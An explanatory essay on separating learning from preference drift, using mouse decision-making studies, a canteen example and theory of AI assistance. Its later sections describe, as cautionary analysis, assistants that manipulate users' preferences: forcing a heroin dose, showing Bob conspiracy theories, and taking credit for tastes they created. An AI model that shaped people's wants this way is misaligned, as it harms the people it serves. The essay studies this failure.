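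### When to expect sudden changes

Preferring few switches makes sense when a known event could have changed what someone wants. For example, Ruth might become a vegetarian, or start a medicine that makes spicy food unpleasant. Preferring few switches also makes sense for goals that replace one another within a day, such as when someone stops looking for water after a drink.

Assuming a single switch makes less sense for boredom, habit, ageing or acquired tastes, which can develop over months. In Ruth's record, the best single switch comes after week eight. A manager who relied on this switch would look for something that happened in week nine and might blame a new cook for a change that had been under way for two months. She would also expect Ruth to choose curry at 73% of lunches in the last block, when Ruth chose it at 90%.

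Combining people's records can create the opposite mistake. If 100 employees each switch from soup to curry on a different day, the canteen's curry sales rise smoothly even though nobody changed gradually. The manager needs to look at individual records before deciding whether the change was sudden or slow.

Even then, a sudden change isn't necessarily drift. One mouthful could show Ruth that the curry isn't greasy, and she might switch that day.

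A limit on the size of drift is more useful than one on its shape if the manager can justify it independently. She could look at customers who have eaten both dishes for years and have little left to learn. If their reward gaps move by at most 0.2 points a block, and the same limit applies to Ruth, drift could account for at most 0.8 points of the 4.2-point rise in her fitted gap. Learning would have to account for at least 3.4. But long-standing customers may have stopped acquiring new tastes, so the limit could be too strict for someone who has just discovered curry.

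## Dividing observed change between learning and drift in animal experiments

The manager could say how much of Ruth's change came from learning only because a limit on drift was available from another source. Neuroscientists have similarly divided change in mice between learning and drift. They have far more choices to analyze, and they also decide which choices are rewarded.

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, studied 13 mice learning the standard training task of the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of several laboratories. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, sometimes very faintly, and the mouse turns a wheel to report the side, earning water if it is correct. The analysis covers each mouse's first 6,000 trials, 78,000 in all. In those trials, most of the mice went from guessing to getting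 more than 70% of the easy patterns right.

### A learning step plus noise

Two weights describe how a mouse chooses. Its *bias* is its tendency to choose right whatever is on the screen, and its *sensitivity* is how strongly the pattern affects its choice. If s is the contrast of the pattern, counted as negative when the pattern is on the left, the log odds of choosing right are

$$w_{\text{bias}} + w_{\text{sensitivity}}\, s$$

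If a mouse has a bias of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 2, its log odds of choosing right are 1.2 when it sees a half-contrast pattern on the right, so it chooses right 77% of the time.

After each trial, each weight changes by a learning step plus noise:

$$\Delta w_k = \alpha_k\, r\, \epsilon\, (1 - p)\, x_k + \eta_k$$

The reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. ε is +1 if the mouse chose right and −1 if it chose left, p is the probability that it would make that choice, and x is 1 for the bias and s for the sensitivity. The learning rate is α, and η is a random change drawn from a bell curve. If the mouse in the example correctly chooses right, a learning rate of 0.1 raises its bias by 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.023 and its sensitivity by half as much. If it chooses left, r is 0, so the rule predicts no learning and any change must come from the noise η.

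This learning step is a standard rule called REINFORCE. When both weights have the same learning rate, the average step follows the gradient of expected reward, as do the learners whose rewards Ramponi and colleagues recovered.

To fit the model, Ashwood and colleagues estimate 12,000 weights for each mouse (two per trial), along with the learning rates and the amount of noise. They first fix the rates and the noise, and find the most probable path for the weights given the mouse's choices. They then adjust the rates and the noise to make the whole record of choices more probable, and repeat both stages until the estimates stop changing much. When they tried this on a simulated mouse that followed the rule, they recovered its weights, learning rates and noise.

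### From 30% to 92%

Ashwood and colleagues measure learning by calculating how much of each estimated change in the weights lies along the direction the rule predicts. Under the basic rule, with one learning rate for both weights, the average was 30%. They then gave each weight its own learning rate and its own *baseline*, a constant they subtract from the reward before calculating the step. The average rose to 92% for the same mice and choices.

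These percentages are shares of squared length, so a change exactly opposite to the predicted one would count as 100%. With only two weights, changes in random directions would average 50% wherever the rule predicts a step. The basic rule predicts no step after an error, so it can't account for any change on those trials.

A baseline lets the mouse learn from errors too, because it changes the *effective reward*:

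| Baseline | Effective reward if correct | Effective reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The fitted baselines were often negative, which makes a mouse more likely to repeat a mistake after making it. The positive ones were above 1, so a mouse becomes less likely to repeat a choice that has just earned it water.

On average, though, the effects of a constant baseline cancel out. If we ignore the learning rate and use no baseline, the bias of the mouse that correctly chooses right 77% of the time rises by 0.23 after a correct choice and stays the same after an error, an average rise of 0.177. With a baseline of −0.5, it rises by 0.345 after a correct choice and falls by 0.385 after an error, and the average is still 0.177. The baseline only makes the bias follow the mouse's own recent choices more closely. Some of the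 change in the 92% attributed to learning therefore doesn't, on average, bring the mouse any more water.

Unequal learning rates do change the average direction. In every mouse, the bias had a higher learning rate than the sensitivity. Suppose the steepest route to more water would change the sensitivity by 2 units for every 1 unit of bias. If the bias learns four times as fast, the mouse changes its bias by 4 units for every 2 of sensitivity. It still tends to earn more water, but takes a less direct route. One mouse's bias swung between left and right while its sensitivity slowly rose, and its path looked quite different from that of a simulated mouse with equal rates. Ashwood and colleagues conclude that the mice's updates don't follow the direction that maximises expected reward. An observer who assumed that they did would infer the wrong reward from those updates.

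In 19 rats that had to judge which of two tones was louder, the basic rule again failed to explain most of the change, while the rule with baselines explained most of it in the majority of the rats.

### Recovery with the right and the wrong rule

Ashwood and colleagues also simulated mice to see what happens when the researcher assumes the wrong rule. They used four models: no learning, one learning rate, separate learning rates, and separate rates with baselines. They generated 10,000 trials from each model and fitted all four models to each set of trials.

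All 16 fits recovered the path of the weights accurately, but the part attributed to learning varied greatly with the assumed rule. A researcher can therefore describe accurately how an animal's behaviour changed and still be badly wrong about how much of the change was learning.

The Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters as the Bayesian criterion does, picked the correct model in all four cases. Among the real mice, it favoured the rule with baselines most often, though the best rule varied from mouse to mouse. This is reasonable evidence that baselines improve the description. But the candidates in the simulations always included the true rule, and a real mouse may follow none of them.

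The NeurIPS reviewers of *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* (2020) raised this problem of a mismatched rule. They also asked for a comparison with rules that learn the value of each option, which are more common in the field. One pointed out that the paper didn't show how well its best models fitted held-out data. The published supplement includes the mismatch simulations, but the paper still lacks the comparison and the held-out results.

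### What the noise represents

The noise in this model is drift in the mouse's policy. The model fixes the reward at 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error on all 6,000 trials, so the study does not show that the mouse's reward drifts. The noise includes changes caused by fatigue, distraction, or learning that the rule doesn't cover. It could also include changes in how much the mouse wants water, but nobody could distinguish those from the rest.

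The model with no learning comes closest to a drift explanation. Its weights follow a random walk, and we can read its log odds as the reward gap of a softmax agent. On this reading, the mouse's preferences for choosing right and for choosing the side with the pattern both drift at random. For most of the mice, the model with separate learning rates scored better. This is some evidence against random drift, which would not favor changes in sensitivity that earn the mouse more water. But, as before, a model whose reward drifted exactly as the learning rule prescribes would have scored just as well.

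The division also depends on knowing which answers earned water, since nobody can calculate the learning step without r. The experimenters knew this because they had set up the task. Most people who observe other people, including the canteen manager, don't. The experimenters still had to assume that the mouse wanted water equally throughout, because they knew only what it received.

### Mice whose rewards change

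Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume the drift explanation instead. They studied two groups of ten mice that roamed a maze with 127 locations in the dark for seven hours. One group was short of water and could find some at the end of one passage. The other was not short of water, and its maze had none.

The reward for being at location s at time t is a blend of a few maps:

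$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s)$$

Each map u gives the reward at each location, and its weight α (no longer a learning rate) follows a random walk. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow fitted the maps and weights to 80% of 200 trips by the thirsty mice, and held out the rest. They found one map in which the water was rewarding and another in which the way out (home) was. Water was worth more when a mouse entered, but home was worth more after about six seconds. For the other group, they used 207 trips and found a home map and an "explore" map in which many places in the maze were rewarding.

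In a simulation with known rewards, the method recovered both the maps and the weights. On held-out trips, it predicted the real mice's behavior much better than two methods that assume a fixed reward. But Ashwood, Jha and Pillow also used held-out trips to choose settings such as the number of maps, which probably made its lead look larger than it was.

Neither fixed-reward method accounted for learning by the mice. The 2020 study assumed a fixed reward for mice that were still learning. In the 2022 study, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow let the reward change and used mice that had probably learned most of what they needed. They selected similar trips with a clustering procedure that left out roughly the first 25 by each mouse, which they considered an advantage because they weren't studying learning. Each assumption suits its own data, but neither study shows how well the other explanation would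 have fit.

These rewards also may not have drifted in the sense used here. A fixed reward can depend on circumstances that can recur, such as thirst. A mouse that always wants water when it is thirsty and wants to go home when it isn't could make the same trips.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* models the same trips with sudden switches between rewards. With two rewards, labeled "thirsty" and "tired" for the water-restricted mice, this model predicted the held-out trips better than the smooth blend did in both groups. The paper suggests that a step function describes the mice's changing intentions better than a smooth curve. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers ran their own method from ten starting points and kept the result that did best on the test trips, while they ran the smooth model with the best settings its creators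 had supplied.

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, use much longer records from the thirsty mice, 238 stretches of 500 steps. They let the chance of switching rewards depend on where the mouse is, and let the reward depend on where it has just been. Both changes improved predictions on the held-out fifth of the data. Of the three rewards they found, the "explore" reward gave a mouse already at the water 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. This makes sense because the mouse could get water there at most once every 90 seconds.

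Letting the reward depend on three or four recent locations instead of two improved the predictions further. Ke and colleagues suggest that the mouse may not know the whole maze and so relies on a longer history. But their model does not include the mouse's beliefs, so it can only represent any ignorance as part of the reward. They justify treating the mice as optimal by noting that the animals were taking the best path to the water within the first hour.

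Ke and colleagues also compared some inferred rewards with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The recordings came from another experiment, in which mice wandered around an empty arena. The method divided the mice's behaviour into five modes, each with its own reward. The correlation between inferred reward and dopamine was 0.40 and 0.48 in two modes, and between 0.04 and 0.27 in the other three. These results modestly support the inferred rewards, but they don't favour drift over learning, since many neuroscientists think dopamine also drives learning.

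### Learning rules from neural networks

Researchers can model a mouse's learning without specifying the learning rule in advance. In *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025) return to the wheel task and replace REINFORCE with a neural network. The network computes the change in the mouse's weights from the current weights, the pattern, the choice and the outcome. A second version adds a recurrent network to carry information forward from earlier trials.

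They trained both versions on some of the mice and predicted the choices of others, so they had the held-out test that the 2020 study lacked:

| Learning rule | Log-likelihood for held-out mice |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | −60,576 |
| Network without memory | −60,360 |
| Network without memory, with the previous trial also affecting the choice | −60,168 |
| Network with memory | −59,892 |

The network with memory beat REINFORCE by 684 points and the network without memory by 468. It still beat the network without memory when Liu and colleagues gave the two the same number of parameters. In the fitted rule, the weights changed more after a run of rewarded trials than after a run of unrewarded ones, and this effect extended back over several trials. The networks also confirmed the odd result that, after a mistake, the weights moved in a direction that made the mouse less accurate, as they would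 with a negative baseline.

Liu and colleagues interpret the effect of past rewards as part of how mice learn, but changing motivation could produce a similar effect. When a mouse is keener on water, it may pay more attention, get more trials right and learn more from each one. Large updates would then tend to follow runs of success even if past rewards had no effect on learning. The network receives a 1 for each correct answer whether the mouse is thirsty or full, so it could represent the difference only through its memory of earlier trials.

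Their method also pools the animals, which can hide differences between them, and it has no noise term, so it can't divide change into learning and noise as the 2020 study did. Different networks can also fit the choices about equally well. When Liu and colleagues repeated the fitting from different random starting points, the exact rule varied a little, but the effects of errors and past rewards remained. Fitting separate networks to the first and second halves of training didn't improve the predictions.

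Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring single-animal learning objectives in mice decision-making*, fit each mouse separately and still separate learning from noise. They infer the objective that drives a mouse's learning instead of assuming that it is expected reward. They report that forgetting and a mixture of standard update rules describe the mice better. Forgetting could explain some of the change that would count as noise under a simpler rule, and it can also make behaviour worse without any change in what the animal wants.

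### Comparing the explanations on the same data

The best way to choose between learning and reward drift would be to fit both to the same choices and see which better predicts choices that neither has seen. These studies mostly compare different versions of one explanation:

| Study | Reward | Does the mouse learn? | Compared on held-out data with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues, wheel task | Fixed | Yes | Nothing |
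| Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, maze | Changes smoothly | No | Fixed rewards |
| *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning*, maze | Switches | No | Smoothly changing rewards |
| *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning*, two spouts | Switches | Not explicitly | One fixed reward and a learning model |
| Ke and colleagues, maze and arena | Switches | No | Fixed rewards, simpler switching rewards and models without rewards |
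| Liu and colleagues, wheel task | Fixed | Yes | Other learning rules |

The two-spout experiment comes closest to separating learning from drift. Nine mice chose between a left and a right spout, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing correctly on about three-quarters of recent trials, the water moved to the other spout. The researchers compared the switching-reward models with a learning model that keeps an estimate of each spout's value and lets the estimates fade. They report that models with several rewards predicted held-out sessions much better than a model with one.

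But this doesn't separate drift from learning, because the reward in their models depends on the mouse's last three choices and their outcomes. One of the three rewards they found, "exploitation", favours staying at a spout that has just given water and leaving one that hasn't, which is what a good learner would do in this task. The reward therefore contains a learning rule, as it did in the greedy pair. Even if this model clearly outperformed the learning model, that wouldn't show that the mice's wants had changed.

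A more decisive experiment would change the reward and the information separately. Researchers could give some trained mice plenty of water before a session, which makes them want water less but teaches them nothing about the task. For other mice, they could keep thirst the same and reverse which answer earns water. A method that divides change correctly should attribute the first change to the reward (unless the reward function already takes thirst into account) and the second to learning. Researchers would also need to fit a fixed-reward learner and a drifting-reward agent to both groups, and decide in advance how the reward may depend on past outcomes. Otherwise the drifting reward could again account for changes that the learning rule produced.

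## What an assistant does under each explanation

Neuroscientists who mistake learning for drift describe a mouse wrongly without changing the water it gets, but software that makes the same mistake when acting for someone can change what that person gets. Suppose the canteen installs an app that can order Ruth's lunch. The app has her original record, which goes from nine soups in the first fortnight to nine curries in the last.

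If Ruth was learning, her early soups were partly mistakes, and her recent choices are better evidence of what she wanted all along. The app could have helped most by getting her to the curry sooner, which would have reduced her regret by up to 55 points. If her taste drifted, each choice was right when she made it, apart from the noise. Based on the earlier fortnightly gaps, eating curry every day would have left her about 23 points worse off than her own choices did.

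### The cost of each misreading

By the end of week ten, both explanations imply that Ruth prefers the curry by 2.2 points, but they can lead to different predictions about her future preferences. Suppose the manager expects a drifting taste to swing back, because someone who tired of lentils may tire of curry too. In weeks 19 and 20, Ruth would then prefer the soup by 2.2 points if her taste had been drifting, but would still prefer the curry if she had been learning. The app has to order tomorrow's lunch. It can also book ten lunches for weeks 19 and 20, but nobody can change those bookings later.

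| Decision at the end of week ten | Loss if she was learning and the app assumes drift | Loss if her taste drifts and the app assumes learning |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's lunch | 0 | 0 |
| Ten lunches in weeks 19 and 20 | 22 | 22 |

Booking five of each dish would lose 11 points under either explanation. This is half the maximum loss, as we would expect from the earlier regret bound.

The second row depends on the forecast. If Ruth's reward were forecast to drift further towards the curry, the app would book curry under both explanations, and neither mistake would lose any points. The pattern reverses for a new employee who is about to follow Ruth's path. In her first week, the two explanations imply different choices for that day's lunch, a difference of 2.2 points a day, but the same choice for week ten.

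### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan and colleagues add an assistant to their model of a person learning about a fixed reward. In each round, the person requests an option, the assistant decides which option she gets, and she learns from the result. The assistant sees only her requests.

Someone who already knows what she likes, and only slips occasionally, is easy to help. The assistant can give her whatever she has requested most often, and its total expected regret stays finite however long it works for her. But this rule can trap a learner. Take the Ruth who values soup at 5 and curry at 7 but first guesses that curry is worth 2, and suppose she always requests the dish with the higher estimate. She requests soup every day, the app serves it every day, and she loses 2 points a lunch forever. Chan and colleagues prove that a learner and an assistant can lock each other into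 a mistake like this. (The guarantees for copying a no-regret learner don't apply, because this Ruth isn't one.)

The assistant can fix this by serving every option occasionally, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise serving the most requested one. This works if the person most often requests the option that has given her the best average so far. If the app serves Ruth curry on days 5 and 10, her estimate of it rises to 4.5 and then 5.3, and she requests it from day 11. By day 21, she has requested curry more often than soup, and the app makes it her usual lunch.

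Chan and colleagues also trained assistants for several kinds of simulated learner, each choosing among four options for 50 rounds. An assistant with the right model of the learner reduced regret for all four kinds that had room to improve. An assistant that treated the learner as already knowing her preferences did worse than no assistant for four of the five kinds tested. A learner that usually picked the best option so far and occasionally picked at random gained 2.1 points from an assistant with the right model and lost 4.0 from one that ignored learning.

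Someone who learns badly alone can be easier to help than a better learner. A person who repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure never settles on one option, so she does badly alone. But an assistant can always tell from her next request whether the last result was good. With the right assistant, her regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

In another version, the assistant either chooses for the person or lets her choose, and learns about her only when she chooses. The trained assistants first tried the options evenly so that she could form good estimates, then watched her choose, and finally took over with their best guess. This is a sensible way to help someone discover a fixed reward. But if Ruth's taste drifts, the assistant may serve her food she doesn't want while it tries the options, and once it has taken over it will never see her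 change her mind.

### When creating a desire looks like discovering one

If the app serves Ruth curries she didn't ask for and she then starts asking for them, the app may have helped her discover a preference or given her a new one. Many models of assistance leave out the second possibility. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share a reward that the machine has to infer from what the person does. The game assumes that the person already knows this reward, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still does.

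Armstrong examines the consequences in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, a 2020 post that began as a reply to Rohin Shah. Shah had pointed out that the reward in such a game must stay fixed within an episode (one run of the game). The machine can therefore conclude that a person wants heroin without knowing it, or that she doesn't want it, but not that she didn't want it this morning and does now.

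Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked first, but would accept it after a forced dose. Armstrong describes a single reward that fits both answers. It favours no heroin if the question comes first, and heroin if the dose comes first. A machine that finds this reward plausible will conclude that it should skip the question and force the dose. It can reach this conclusion without having drugged anyone, just by predicting both answers.

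By the same reasoning, the app would get credit for a taste it had created. Suppose Ruth preferred the soup by 2.2 points, the app served her ten curries anyway, and she came to prefer the curry by 2.2. By her taste at the time, those ten lunches were worth 22 points less to her than soup would have been. Under a fixed-reward model, her new requests would be evidence that she had always preferred curry, so the same lunches would count as a gain of 22 points.

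We can't avoid this by banning rewards that depend on circumstances. As Armstrong notes, wanting food when hungry but not when full has the same form, and nobody finds that suspicious. Banning assistants from changing what people want would also go too far. Someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries might come to love them after trying a few, and most of us would be happy for an assistant to suggest it. The strawberry case and the one we want to avoid both begin with a refusal and end with a request, so the designer has to specify how they differ.

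Shah replied that he had made a narrower claim, that the best policy for an assistance game won't manipulate its own inference, judged by the prior over rewards that the designer gave it. Armstrong added a note saying that he had misunderstood Shah's point. Shah agreed that it would be strange and probably unsafe to consider every possible reward while assuming that people are rational.

Newer theory allows some drift. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person's preference differ in every round. The person sees her current preference, and the assistant sees her action and, afterwards, the reward they share. The paper's algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. This guarantee requires the whole sequence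 of preferences to be settled before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences can respond to earlier rounds. The guarantee therefore covers Ruth if she tires of lentils by herself, but not if the app changes her taste or she is still finding out what she likes.

### Which reward counts

Even an assistant that knows exactly how Ruth's taste drifts has to decide which of her tastes to serve. The table compares three plans for the original 50 lunches, assuming that what she eats doesn't affect her taste. It gives each plan's total in points relative to having soup every day.

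| Plan | By her taste in the first fortnight | By her taste on the day | By her taste in the last fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup every day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soup for six weeks, then curry | −44 | 33 | 44 |
| Curry every day | −110 | 0 | 110 |

Each column favours a different plan. If Ruth was learning, only the last column would be right.

The choice matters more when the assistant can affect her taste. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward that changes over time, partly in response to the assistant's actions. In its main example, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Before seeing them, Bob rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100.

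If the assistant scores each moment by Bob's reward at that moment, the change becomes worthwhile from the third step, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than he gets if the assistant does nothing. If it scores everything by his final reward, the change is worthwhile after one step. Scoring by his initial reward protects Bob as he is now, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant would keep him one, even if he later had doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

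Carroll and colleagues argue that current methods come close to these three objectives, though no one chose them. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time resembles the first. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles the second, and learning a reward once and then optimising it can resemble the third. Planning less far ahead helps only sometimes, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and does its harm later. They compare eight objectives and find that each either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful.

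Another of their examples uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to what happened to Bob, so a rule based only on the numbers can't give the answers they want in both cases.

We might say that Diana learned something and Bob was misled. Carroll and colleagues' model can't express this difference directly, because it combines beliefs, moods and preferences in one "cognitive state". They agree that it would be strange to call a mere change of belief a change of reward, but point out that methods for learning rewards usually mix the two. *Constructive Alignment* proposes tracking beliefs and preferences separately. This would help if we could measure them separately, but neither can be observed directly.

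*Constructive Alignment* also asks whether a person will endorse what happened to her, given the preferences she has at the end. This test alone would approve of what happened to Bob, so the proposal limits how far an assistant may shift someone's beliefs and preferences, though somebody still has to set those limits.

### Is there a fixed reward to discover?

These difficulties would be smaller if people were mostly discovering values they already had, and people often talk as if they were. Someone who says "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I hated it" is reporting a mistaken belief about herself. On this view, enjoyment and disappointment are evidence about what a person values, and she weighs them like any other evidence. If Ruth has a cold and finds the curry bland, her felt reward falls, but she blames the cold and doesn't lower her estimate of how much she values curry.

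The fixed-reward explanation describes well how people reason about themselves, and it gives an assistant the clear job of helping them get better evidence. But people can reason carefully about a fixed reward that doesn't exist. They also say "I used to care about football", which describes a change rather than a mistake. If Ruth eats her first oyster and likes it, she can't determine from anything she observes whether she liked oysters all along.

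Even blaming the cold is a choice of interpretation, because Ruth could equally say that she values curry when she is well and something blander when she is ill. Two people could share all the evidence and still disagree about which account is right. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a single "true reward function", and argue that if she did, we would probably have no way to find out what it was.

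If Ruth has a fixed reward, her estimates should approach it whatever order she tries things in, as long as she tries enough of them. If she doesn't, an assistant that decides what she tries first may also be deciding what she ends up wanting. Nobody can test which is true by having Ruth start her life over and try things in a different order.

### What to do while undecided

An assistant can be useful before it knows which explanation is right. It can give each one a probability and look for actions that do well under both, such as tomorrow's curry. For weeks 19 and 20, the app could let Ruth choose on the day. Under either explanation, she would lose about 2.2 points over the ten lunches through her usual noise. Booking curry would lose, on average, 22 points times the probability of drift, and booking soup would lose 22 times the probability of learning. The app should therefore leave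 the choice to her unless one explanation is more than 90% likely.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a stricter rule. An assistant may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward the person could come to have. The app could warn Ruth that her chosen dish is about to sell out, which she would welcome whatever her taste, but it could hardly ever choose between soup and curry for her. *Constructive Alignment* objects that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing. A less demanding version would consider only the rewards that remain plausible, but someone would have to decide which those are.

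The app can also look for evidence that separates the explanations, if the evidence is worth the points lost in getting it. The earlier test of a four-week break from curry would lose Ruth about 40 points at her present preference, while the bookings put only 22 at risk. She would lose less if the app waited until the kitchen ran out of curry anyway. When the canteen adds a new dish that isn't greasy, the app could tell some customers so and compare their first orders with everyone else's. As with the free tasting, only customers who had expected grease have a reason to respond.

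Even after one explanation looks likely, the app should let Ruth choose some lunches, because otherwise it can't detect a change. It should also record which lunches it chose. If she asks for curry after a month of curries that the app ordered, her request is weaker evidence that she wanted it all along.
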